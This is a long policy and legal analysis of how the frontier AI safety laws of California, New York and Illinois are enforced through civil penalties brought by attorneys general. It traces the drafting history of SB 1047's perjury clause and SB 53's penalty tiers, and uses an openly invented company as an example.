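# Why frontier AI safety laws rely on civil penalties sought by attorneys general

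## Who can enforce a law, and with what penalties

Frontier AI safety laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies training the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The first in the United States were state laws, enacted by California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The main sanction in all three laws is a civil penalty, which is money a company pays to the state after a civil lawsuit by the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. None of the laws makes unsafe development a new crime or gives injured members of the public a right to sue under it.

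The laws apply to "frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definitions closely follow New York's, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, must report serious incidents, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

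These laws mostly require disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that under California's approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get the power to check. This approach depends on accurate reports, so a false report is a fair test of how anyone would enforce it.

### One false report, three kinds of case

Tallow AI is an invented company with revenue of a few billion dollars. It releases a model along with a report stating that outside testers found the model gave no useful help in making biological weapons. The testers had actually found that it did give useful help, and Tallow's chief technology officer had read their findings before she approved the report. Eight months later, a man follows the model's advice to make a toxin and poisons six people.

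A prosecution starts with a public prosecutor, usually a county's district attorney or, for federal crimes, a United States attorney. The six victims can complain to that office but cannot make it bring charges. The prosecutor also needs a crime that fits the facts. Perjury, the obvious candidate, does not fit because it covers only statements made under oath or under penalty of perjury, which an ordinary company report is not. An early version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), from April 2024, would have narrowed that gap by requiring a developer that judged its model free of hazardous capabilities to certify the basis for that judgement under penalty of perjury.

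Suppose the chief technology officer had signed such a certificate. The prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt: that the statement was false, that it was material, and that she knew it was false when she signed. The last element, her mental state, is often the hardest to prove, because the prosecutor has to show what she was thinking and may have no emails that record it. Jurors who think only that she probably knew must acquit. If they convict, she can go to prison. Prosecutors can also charge companies, but a court can only fine a convicted company or put it under supervision.

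Older criminal laws might fit Tallow's conduct better. If the company used the report to sell shares, a federal prosecutor could consider securities fraud. The frontier laws create no new crime, but they leave existing criminal liability unchanged. The Illinois act, for example, expressly adds its duties to those under other law.

In a government civil suit, the attorney general decides whether to sue in the state's name. The state must ordinarily prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. Under SB 53, the law California enacted in 2025, the attorney general would have to show that Tallow made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not that anyone had been poisoned. By contrast, the main monetary penalty on developers in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)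 applied only to a violation that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The attorney general also would not have to prove that the chief technology officer knew the truth. SB 53 exempts a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and the New York and Illinois laws have the same exemption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed this exemption among the late changes to SB 53. An officer who sincerely believed the report but had never opened the testers' findings would meet the first condition and might well fail the second. The civil ban can therefore apply to careless false statements, which perjury does not cover.

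If Tallow loses, it pays a penalty to the state, and the six victims get none of the money. Nobody goes to prison, and the chief technology officer owes nothing personally, because the penalty sections name the developer. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million is also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not face these penalties, because those sections in all three laws cover only large developers.

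Legislatures can choose whether to treat a deliberate lie as a criminal or a civil matter. The California Legislature's *AB 1135* (2007), a bill about signed written reports, set a civil penalty of up to $20,000 for declaring as true something material that one knows to be false. That is close to the definition of perjury, but the bill provided for a lawsuit by the attorney general instead of a prosecution. It also exempted forecasts, recommendations and opinions. The exemption would matter to Tallow, because a safety report usually contains many claims of fact, such as "testers found no useful help", and many forecasts, such as "we expect this model to be safe".

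In a private suit, the victims decide whether to sue. They too need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, but they must also prove that Tallow's conduct caused their injuries. If they win, Tallow pays damages to them rather than to the state, and again no one goes to prison.

How much the victims must prove depends on whether the legislature gave them a private right of action, a statutory right for someone other than the government to sue over a violation. Another Illinois AI bill from the same session, about users' data, included a line allowing any user "aggrieved by a violation of this Act" to bring a civil action. With a clause like that in a frontier law, the victims could sue over the false report itself. Without one, they must rely on older law. A fraud claim would probably fail, since it generally requires that the victim relied on the lie, and the people who were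 poisoned had most likely never read Tallow's report. A claim that Tallow was negligent in releasing the model is more promising. Tallow would answer that the poisoner caused the harm, and New York's law expressly preserves a developer's freedom to argue that someone else was responsible.

The same report can lead to both a criminal case and a civil one. If an officer is acquitted, the company can still lose the civil suit, because evidence that leaves a reasonable doubt about a claim may still show that the claim is more likely true than not.

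### Why the attorney general

Every American state has an attorney general. In California, New York and Illinois, voters elect the attorney general, who runs a large legal department that defends the state in court and sues on its behalf over matters such as consumer fraud, pollution and monopoly. The office learns of a possible violation from a complaint, an employee or a news story, investigates, and then has to persuade a judge. A specialist regulator, by contrast, typically writes detailed rules, examines companies routinely and can often impose fines itself.

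No state had a specialist regulator of frontier models when these bills appeared. Creating one takes money, appointments and technical staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The attorney general already has lawyers, investigators and the authority to go to court, so a legislature can assign that office a new statute to enforce at little visible cost. It is an inference that legislatures chose attorneys general for this reason, but the drafting history fits it.

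The California Legislature's April 2024 text of SB 1047 would have created something like a regulator, a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology that would review developers' certifications, issue guidance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. By August, the bill had replaced the division with a nine-member board that would approve regulations, and developers would have sent their compliance statements straight to the attorney general. In both versions, the attorney general would have brought the lawsuits. The April text required the office to sue ("shall") if it had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, while the August text permitted it to sue ("may").

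The mid-2025 version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general run the incident-reporting system, update the definition of a large developer and seek the penalties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law moved incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and left the attorney general to bring the lawsuits.

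New York and Illinois also split the work between an agency and the attorney general. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that receives incident reports and must consider passing them to the attorney general. Illinois developers report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The New York office can fine a developer $1,000 a day after a hearing, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, and the Illinois agency has a matching power. But those fines concern a registration filing that lists owners and contacts, so the attorney general would still handle Tallow's false safety report.

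### The four texts side by side

Of the four, only SB 53 is in force, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York uses the term "chapter amendment" for this kind of follow-up bill, whose terms the governor and legislature settle at signing. The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

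The penalty terms come from the final SB 1047 text, from Counsel Stack's *§ 22757.15* (2026) for SB 53, from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and from the Illinois act.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who can sue for the penalty | Maximum civil penalty on developers | Criminal clause | Private right of action for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Attorney general | 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for later violations | None in the final text; perjury clause in the April 2024 text | None |
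| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Effective 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | None | Expressly none |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Effective 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | None | Expressly none |

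Employees are a partial exception to the last column. Whistleblowers can sue under SB 53, but only for injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

The laws marked "None" have different histories, which accounts of them often fail to distinguish. The April text of SB 1047 had a perjury clause, but legislators removed it, and by August an unsworn "statement of compliance" had replaced the certification. Such changes are easy to trace in California because the official digest at the head of a bill identifies any crime the bill would create or expand. A sentence about expanding the crime of perjury appears in the April digest but not in the final bill's digest.

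Neither the April text of SB 1047 nor the final one gave members of the public a right to sue. The April drafters did expect victims to sue under other law, since they told the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. They also let the court award damages to "persons aggrieved", but only in a case brought by the attorney general.

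SB 53 never included criminal penalties. The digests of its successive versions in CalMatters describe a civil penalty and no crime. Legislators did cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The penalty section that New York's governor first signed, which Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) reproduces, ruled out a private right of action and contained no criminal penalty, so the 2026 rewrite removed neither. The rewrite lowered the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, and the new penalty section no longer mentions injunctions. Such changes are harder to trace in Illinois, because the Senate replaced the whole of the introduced text before passing the bill in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The resulting act creates no crime and denies a private right of action.

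## SB 1047 (California, 2024): the perjury clause and its removal

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its one criminal provision would have exposed developers to prosecution for perjury if they gave a state office certain false assurances about their models. Amendments extended the provision to more kinds of statement in the spring, cut it back in June and removed it in August. No version made it a crime to train a dangerous model or to do AI research, though some opponents talked as if the bill did.

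### What a developer had to swear to

The bill began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the finished model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after other people modified it. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

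A developer that made this determination had to explain its basis to the proposed Frontier Model Division in a certificate under penalty of perjury. In return, it was exempt from most of the bill's other duties, such as building in a way to shut the model down and writing a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework). A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, unless an unreasonable risk remained, but it had to meet those duties, test the finished model and file a certificate of compliance every year. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, though not under penalty of perjury.

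At this stage, only developers that claimed the exemption risked prosecution. This made some sense, because a company asking to skip the safety duties was asking the state to take its word. The weakness was that developers had to swear only to their reasoning about a model that did not exist yet.

Wiener soon added some protection for honest errors, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described in its analysis of the March text. A developer that got its determination wrong in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection mattered for the civil duties, since an honest error is not perjury.

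The California Legislature's text of 8 April still required only one sworn certificate. By 5 June, the bill had become the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which required three: one before training, one after testing and release, and one each year. The June text also lowered the standard developers had to meet. Instead of excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, they had to provide "reasonable assurance" that there was none, which the text said did not mean full or practical certainty.

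The certificate before training was removed two weeks later. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that to train a model under the exemption, a developer first had to judge its capabilities, which was impossible without training it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted this complaint at length in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June and proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee also argued that exempting some models of this size made little sense because the bill treated them all as inherently risky.

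| Text | Statements under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|
| 7 February and 8 April | Certificate before training, only from developers claiming the exemption |
| 5 June | Certificate before training, certificate after testing and release, annual certificate |
| Committee's proposed text, 18 June | Certificate within 30 days of first release, annual certificate |
| Final text, passed in August | None |

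The committee's text also changed what the annual certificate had to contain. Developers would still have had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that their protocol would fail to prevent them, both of which require judgement about the future. But the signing officer would also have had to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had read, what testing supported the certificate and how to contact any outside party the company had relied on. An investigator could check these facts against emails and test logs.

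In the invented Tallow AI example, the chief technology officer approved a report that she knew misdescribed the company's outside testing. Under the June text, if she had made the same claim about the testers in the annual certificate, she would have sworn to a plain falsehood about a past event. A prosecutor would have had a much harder case if she had sworn only that Tallow expected its safeguards to hold.

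### What it cost to widen a crime

One possible explanation for the clause's removal is procedural. A California bill that creates or widens a crime needs extra wording. According to the official digest of the February bill, expanding perjury would "impose a state-mandated local program", meaning that state law would give more work to local governments, in this case the counties that pay for prosecutors, public defenders and jails. California's constitution normally requires the state to reimburse them.

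The state does not have to reimburse counties for costs that result from creating a new crime, and the February bill ended with a section that relied on this exception. The counties' costs would have been tiny, because the bill covered so few companies. The Assembly committee estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would have brought them under the bill.

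Removing the perjury clause changed the bill's local program entry from "yes" in earlier digests to "no" in the digest of the California Legislature's final text. But the final digest still marks the bill for review by a fiscal committee, as the February digest did. Because deleting the clause did not spare the bill that review, procedure is a poor explanation for the deletion.

The February digest may also have caused confusion. It put its sentence about perjury right after describing the annual certificate, and it omitted the certificate required before training, the only one developers had to swear to. Anyone who read only the digest would have concluded that every developer had to swear to its compliance each year. That was wrong in February, but amendments had made it true by June.

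### Could a developer go to jail for a wrong forecast?

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the claim that AI developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It also quotes another critic, who accused the bill of letting the Frontier Model Division jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in a letter dated 1 July 2024. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, adding that harms resulting from a model and incorrect predictions about its performance are not perjury either.

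Wiener was right about the claim as Y Combinator put it. Perjury requires knowledge, so an officer who failed to foresee a misuse cannot have lied about it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) more or less accepted this in its reply of 2 August, calling Wiener's account of perjury "generally correct". The firm added that the legal standard was willfulness, meaning a willingness to do the act together with knowledge of the relevant facts. This standard is a little looser than an intention to deceive, but it still excludes a developer who was mistaken.

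The firm's better argument was that officers would have to judge which risks to put in a certificate and how to describe them, and might face prosecution if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The claim about prosecution is overstated. The certificate had to cover harms that a model might "reasonably" cause, which leaves room to omit remote ones, and an omission is perjury only if it makes a sworn statement false and the signer knows it.

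A forecast can be knowingly false if the person making it does not believe it. If an officer swears that she expects her company's safeguards to work, a week after telling the board that they will fail, she has lied about her own expectation, whatever happens to the safeguards later. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Omnicare* (2015), a civil case about investors, when it held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

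California law contains one rule that should have worried developers more than the scenario Y Combinator described. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An officer who swore without qualification that a model could not help anyone make a weapon would risk perjury if she lacked the evidence to know this. Honest belief should still be a defence, since perjury has to be willful, but she would rather not have to rely on it. She could easily avoid the problem by swearing to what the tests found and calling the rest her opinion.

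Harder cases arise when the evidence is mixed. Suppose four of Tallow's five testers found that the model gave no useful help with a toxin, but the fifth thought it did. The chief technology officer reads all five reports, decides the fifth tester was mistaken, and swears that testing found no meaningful help. If someone is later poisoned, a prosecutor may say she knew otherwise. A jury would probably acquit her, but only after an investigation, large legal bills and perhaps a year or two of worry. This is the most plausible form of the fear that the clause would discourage research, and Wiener did not really answer it in his three sentences about perjury.

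Brookings reported that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, though it gave no count. It argued that the threat of perjury more often serves to remind people to tell the truth. The commentary also mentioned a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause as a weapon. That fear deserves some weight, because California has 58 counties with their own elected district attorneys, so the attorney general alone would not have decided whether to prosecute.

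Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, and that the state would therefore learn less from the certificates. It cited research on financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, which found that analysts' decisions got worse once disclosure passed a certain level. The prediction is believable, since public companies already pad their reports with pages of generic risks. But they do so largely because they fear civil suits, so replacing the criminal penalty with a civil one would not have solved the problem. Padding would also have had the least effect on the officer's account of what she had read and checked, because listing hypothetical dangers there would not have protected her.

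Andreessen Horowitz also complained that start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel, while large companies already have many lawyers. The bill's threshold weakens this objection, because by June the bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power had cost more than $100 million. The firm replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over that amount. That is true of some AI start-ups, but companies with that much funding would probably be able to afford outside counsel.

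### Had anyone asked this of executives before?

Andreessen Horowitz called the clause a "deeply troubling and fundamental departure" from how the United States had regulated software. The firm said that, to its knowledge, no software developer had ever had to certify a product's possible risks to a government, under penalty of perjury, before putting it on sale.

But company executives had already been signing certifications under threat of criminal penalties for more than two decades. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's financial condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements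 faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a willful false certification, the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years, compared with a maximum of four years in prison for perjury in California.

The comparison with Section 906 is inexact, because that section covers financial reports and its certifications are not made under penalty of perjury. Accountants and auditors have also had a long time to settle what a fair report looks like, whereas AI developers had hardly begun to do the same for safety. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, told the legislature that its safety policy was less than a year old and that applying it to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". An officer might reasonably hesitate to swear that her company had followed a policy its own staff could interpret in different ways.

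Still, financial reports also contain many predictions. A bank has to estimate how many of its borrowers will not repay, and its executives certify accounts that rest on that estimate, but they do not go to prison if a recession makes it wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley has also been hard to use against executives who say they did not know about a fraud. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

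The narrow claim about software may well be correct, but the burden was not unheard of. The narrow claim describes the February bill quite well, since that bill required a sworn certificate before training, but it was partly out of date by August. Under the committee's June text, a developer's sworn certificate was due up to 30 days after the model's first release, and another was due each year the model stayed in use. By the time of the first certificate, the company would have had a finished model, test results and perhaps some customers.

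### Why keep a criminal penalty for lies?

Few people in the dispute argued strongly for the clause. Its defenders mostly said that it was harmless. Brookings came closest to arguing that it was needed, suggesting that the potential harms were large enough that an intentional lie about a safety protocol might warrant criminal liability, even if prosecutors seldom brought charges.

Another argument for the perjury clause is that it threatened the person who signed, whereas the bill's fines would have fallen on companies. A company cannot serve an officer's sentence for her, so she has a reason to read the test results herself and to refuse to sign if they worry her. Her refusal would be awkward for colleagues who want to release the model. A state that relies on developers' own accounts of their models has few other ways to make one named person care whether those accounts are true.

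Making a crime depend on knowledge may encourage officers to know as little as possible, because someone who has never seen a bad test result cannot lie about it. The June text partly addressed this by requiring the officer to swear to what she had reviewed. If she had reviewed nothing, she would have had to say so or lie. On balance, a narrow clause seems reasonable despite its risks. It would have covered past testing and the officer's own checks, and left forecasts to civil law. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Anthropic proposed that compromise in its letter.

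### The letters of July and August

In the weeks before Wiener dropped the perjury clause, two companies asked the legislature in writing to reconsider or remove it, though they wanted rather different things from the bill as a whole.

On 23 July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company, which would have had to obey the law, offered to support the bill if the legislature accepted all of its amendments. The main amendment would have stopped the state from dictating the contents of safety protocols and instead let a poor protocol count against its developer after a catastrophe. Much further down, in a list of "minor changes", Anthropic asked the legislature to remove mentions of criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" because they were "not essential" to the bill's main aims. It did not claim that the clause would send researchers to jail.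 It also wanted the state to keep its power to act against companies that made materially false statements about their protocols, even if no one had been harmed.

Andreessen Horowitz, which said it managed more than $35 billion and had holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, opposed the bill outright. In its letter of 2 August, the firm devoted a section to the perjury clause and urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider" it. It also complained about the bill's thresholds, its shutdown requirement, its effect on California's economy and its constitutionality.

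Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, summarised them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The new text closely followed some of the requests in Anthropic's letter and departed from others.

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove mentions of perjury and criminal penalties | Done |
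| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, with its main tasks going to the Government Operations Agency |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Exempt smaller modifications of existing models, with a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Done, with a threshold of $10 million |
| Drop the duty of cloud computing providers to check their customers | Refused |
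| Keep enforcement against false statements about protocols before any harm | Not kept for civil penalties on developers |

Brookings credits Anthropic with requesting the most significant of the August changes, which concerned the attorney general's power to sue. There is less evidence that the company got the perjury clause removed, although the timing fits. Calvin attributed the amendments as a whole to conversations with people in industry, universities and the open-source community, without matching individual changes to individual critics. Some change to the penalties was coming anyway, because Wiener had promised the Assembly privacy committee in June, before either company's letter, that he would restructure the bill's enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

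Totals of lobbying spending would not settle the matter either, because California requires companies that lobby to report how much they spend and which bills they try to influence, but not how much they spend on each bill or clause. The letters do show that a potential supporter and a determined opponent both objected to the clause within two weeks of each other, and that the potential supporter thought it unimportant. Removing it would therefore have been a very easy concession for a senator seeking a compromise.

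When Wiener announced the amendments, he said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision and that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government. He did not concede that the clause would have criminalised research.

### What took the clause's place

Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability. Unsworn statements of compliance had replaced the certificates, and Calvin wrote that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply to them.

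That left a weaker civil deterrent than Wiener's explanation suggests. The August amendments also tied civil penalties on developers to harm or an imminent threat, so if Tallow had lied in its statement but endangered nobody, it could have avoided both the bill's largest fines and a perjury charge under the bill. Any punishment would have had to come from California's general laws on false filings. Brookings described liability under those laws as civil, but some of them are criminal.

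Oddly, the amendments were stricter in this respect with auditors than with developers. Calvin noted that the attorney general could seek civil penalties from an auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in an audit report. That standard is close to the mental state that perjury requires. The drafters could have written the same civil penalty for developers.

The fines stayed in the bill. The February version set them at up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. By 5 June the percentages applied only to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices. This made the fine easier to calculate but probably smaller, because development costs can also include data and other expenses. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing power cost at least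 $100 million. At that threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, it would have been $100 million, rising to $300 million for a later violation.

Andreessen Horowitz had called these penalties "massive", and they were far larger than any in the state laws that followed. Legislators kept the percentages from the first version to the last but dropped the perjury clause. If industry pressure alone had decided the matter, they might have dropped the fines first, because companies stood to lose much more from them, and more predictably. The clause also put individuals at risk and was easy to caricature, and even its supporters did not think prosecutors would use it often.

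### The opposition that remained, and the veto

Removing the clause did not win over the bill's main opponents. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI came out against the bill in a letter in late August, after the amendments. OpenAI's arguments, that the federal government should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if the bill passed, were unrelated to perjury. Anthropic became more supportive, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

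Some critics still objected to penalties of any kind. At the end of September, Brookings quoted the trade group Chamber of Progress as saying that the bill would expose new developers to "severe penalties and enforcement actions". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected instead to the shutdown requirement, arguing that it would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off a model once other people have downloaded it. The August text limited that requirement to models under the developer's control.

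The votes suggest that opposition to the bill had grown. The Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, with the perjury clause still in it. After the clause was removed, the Assembly approved the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Since the bill had become milder, the added opposition in the Senate probably came from three months of public argument.

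Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to its scope. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not discuss perjury, which was no longer in the bill, or argue that the fines were too high or that the attorney general was the wrong official to seek them. He seemed to favour penalties in general, saying that there should be severe, clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

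In his veto message, Newsom told later drafters to reconsider which models to regulate, but he did not tell them to avoid criminal penalties. He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. However, anyone who started from the final text of SB 1047 would have had a bill from which the criminal provision had already been removed.

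## SB 53 (California, 2025): a law drafted without crimes

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. Its drafters never wrote a criminal clause. The July 2025 text that added safety duties to the bill provided only for a civil penalty and left the amount blank. For the next two months, legislators and companies argued about how large the penalty should be and which conduct would incur it.

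### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener's modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 in May. On 8 July he added requirements, based on the group's report, that large developers publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about dangerous incidents.

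The working group's case for disclosure drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. AI companies also know more than anyone else about the risks of their products. The group wanted them to share that knowledge and outsiders to check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". It did not endorse any particular bill.

Legislators seem to have got little help from the report on punishment. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 16 July quotes it on scope, disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblowers and audits, but not in the passages on penalties. The quoted lines closest to enforcement are about incentives. The group expected that once every company had to disclose verified risk assessments, any that fell short of best practice would stand out, and that this would start a "race to the top". It also thought that companies able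 to demonstrate good practice might face less liability than under "purely reactive litigation". Both ideas depend on companies making honest disclosures, and neither settles what a state should do if they don't.

Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the report, and said little in public about what he had learned from 2024. At a hearing on 11 September, the Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked him how the state would avoid stifling innovation. Wiener replied that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could squelch innovation, and called his bill "very light touch", according to the San Francisco Public Press (2025). His office stressed in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill did "not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". This was a substantive change from SB 1047, whose main penalties on developers depended on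 harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic, however, did speak of "lessons learned" from the earlier bill, in a letter supporting SB 53. The company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

### Four sizes of penalty, then one

The 8 July text left two penalty amounts blank, one for ordinary violations and one for "willful or reckless" ones. Only the attorney general could sue. The drafters used a company's mental state to set the size of a civil penalty, whereas SB 1047's perjury clause had used knowledge to distinguish a crime from an honest mistake.

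On 16 July, with Wiener's agreement, the Assembly privacy committee set the penalties that the bill had left blank. They varied according to whether the developer acted knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The September rewrite replaced these tiers with a single maximum penalty.

| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in the committee's July amendments | Maximum in the final law |
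|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, and nothing for a first violation fixed within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing without a material risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, as accounts usually describe, but only for repeat offenders who knowingly created a danger. The maximum for a first offence of that kind did not change, and the maximum for an unknowing and harmless violation, such as publishing a document late, rose a hundredfold. The San Francisco Public Press places the $10 million in the "original draft", but the 8 July draft had no figures, and the committee added the $10 million a week later.

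The final law makes the amount depend on how severe the violation was, so that increase is less alarming than it looks. A judge who fined a company $1 million for a late document would be ignoring that instruction. But the drafters did remove a real protection for companies that make small mistakes. In a letter quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained of "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and of having no right to fix a violation before paying for it. In July the Chamber's coalition had asked for 60 days to fix violations. The committee offered 30 days for minor first violations, and the final law allows none.

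Most of the changes came late. In August the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills reach the full Assembly. The bill left the committee on 29 August with one amendment that weakened it, and the 5 September version contained dozens more changes. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate agreed the next day, 29 to 8.

The September text also dropped the July amendments' requirement that each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported any substantial failure to follow the company's safety protocol, and any part of the protocol too vague to determine whether the company had complied. The attorney general would have received a summary within 30 days. The committee had defended the audits by saying that no teacher would let students grade their own exams and expect complete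 honesty.

Losing the audits probably weakened enforcement more than lowering the penalty ceiling did, because audits would have helped the state catch companies in the first place. The higher ceiling would have mattered only when the state caught the same company knowingly creating a danger for a second time.

### What the final clause punishes

The penalty section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is two sentences long. A large frontier developer owes a penalty if it does any of four things:

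- It fails to publish, or send to the state, a "compliant" document that the law requires.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its own safety framework.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires.
- It fails to comply with its own safety framework.

SB 53 does not penalize a company for building an unsafe model or causing a disaster. It sets no penalty for deaths, although the San Francisco Public Press calculated a figure of $20,000 per life by dividing $1 million by 50 deaths. A company that published honest documents, kept to its framework and reported the disaster on time would owe nothing under SB 53, however many people died. If it hid the disaster, it could owe $1 million for failing to report it.

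Because of the word "compliant," the first item also covers incomplete documents, even if they are published on time. A framework, for example, has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

Some duties have no matching penalty. Developers may redact trade secrets and some security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The penalty section does not mention destroying that version early or failing to review the framework every year. The state could probably still penalize a missed review, because the framework must describe how the company will revisit it, and failing to follow the framework is punishable.

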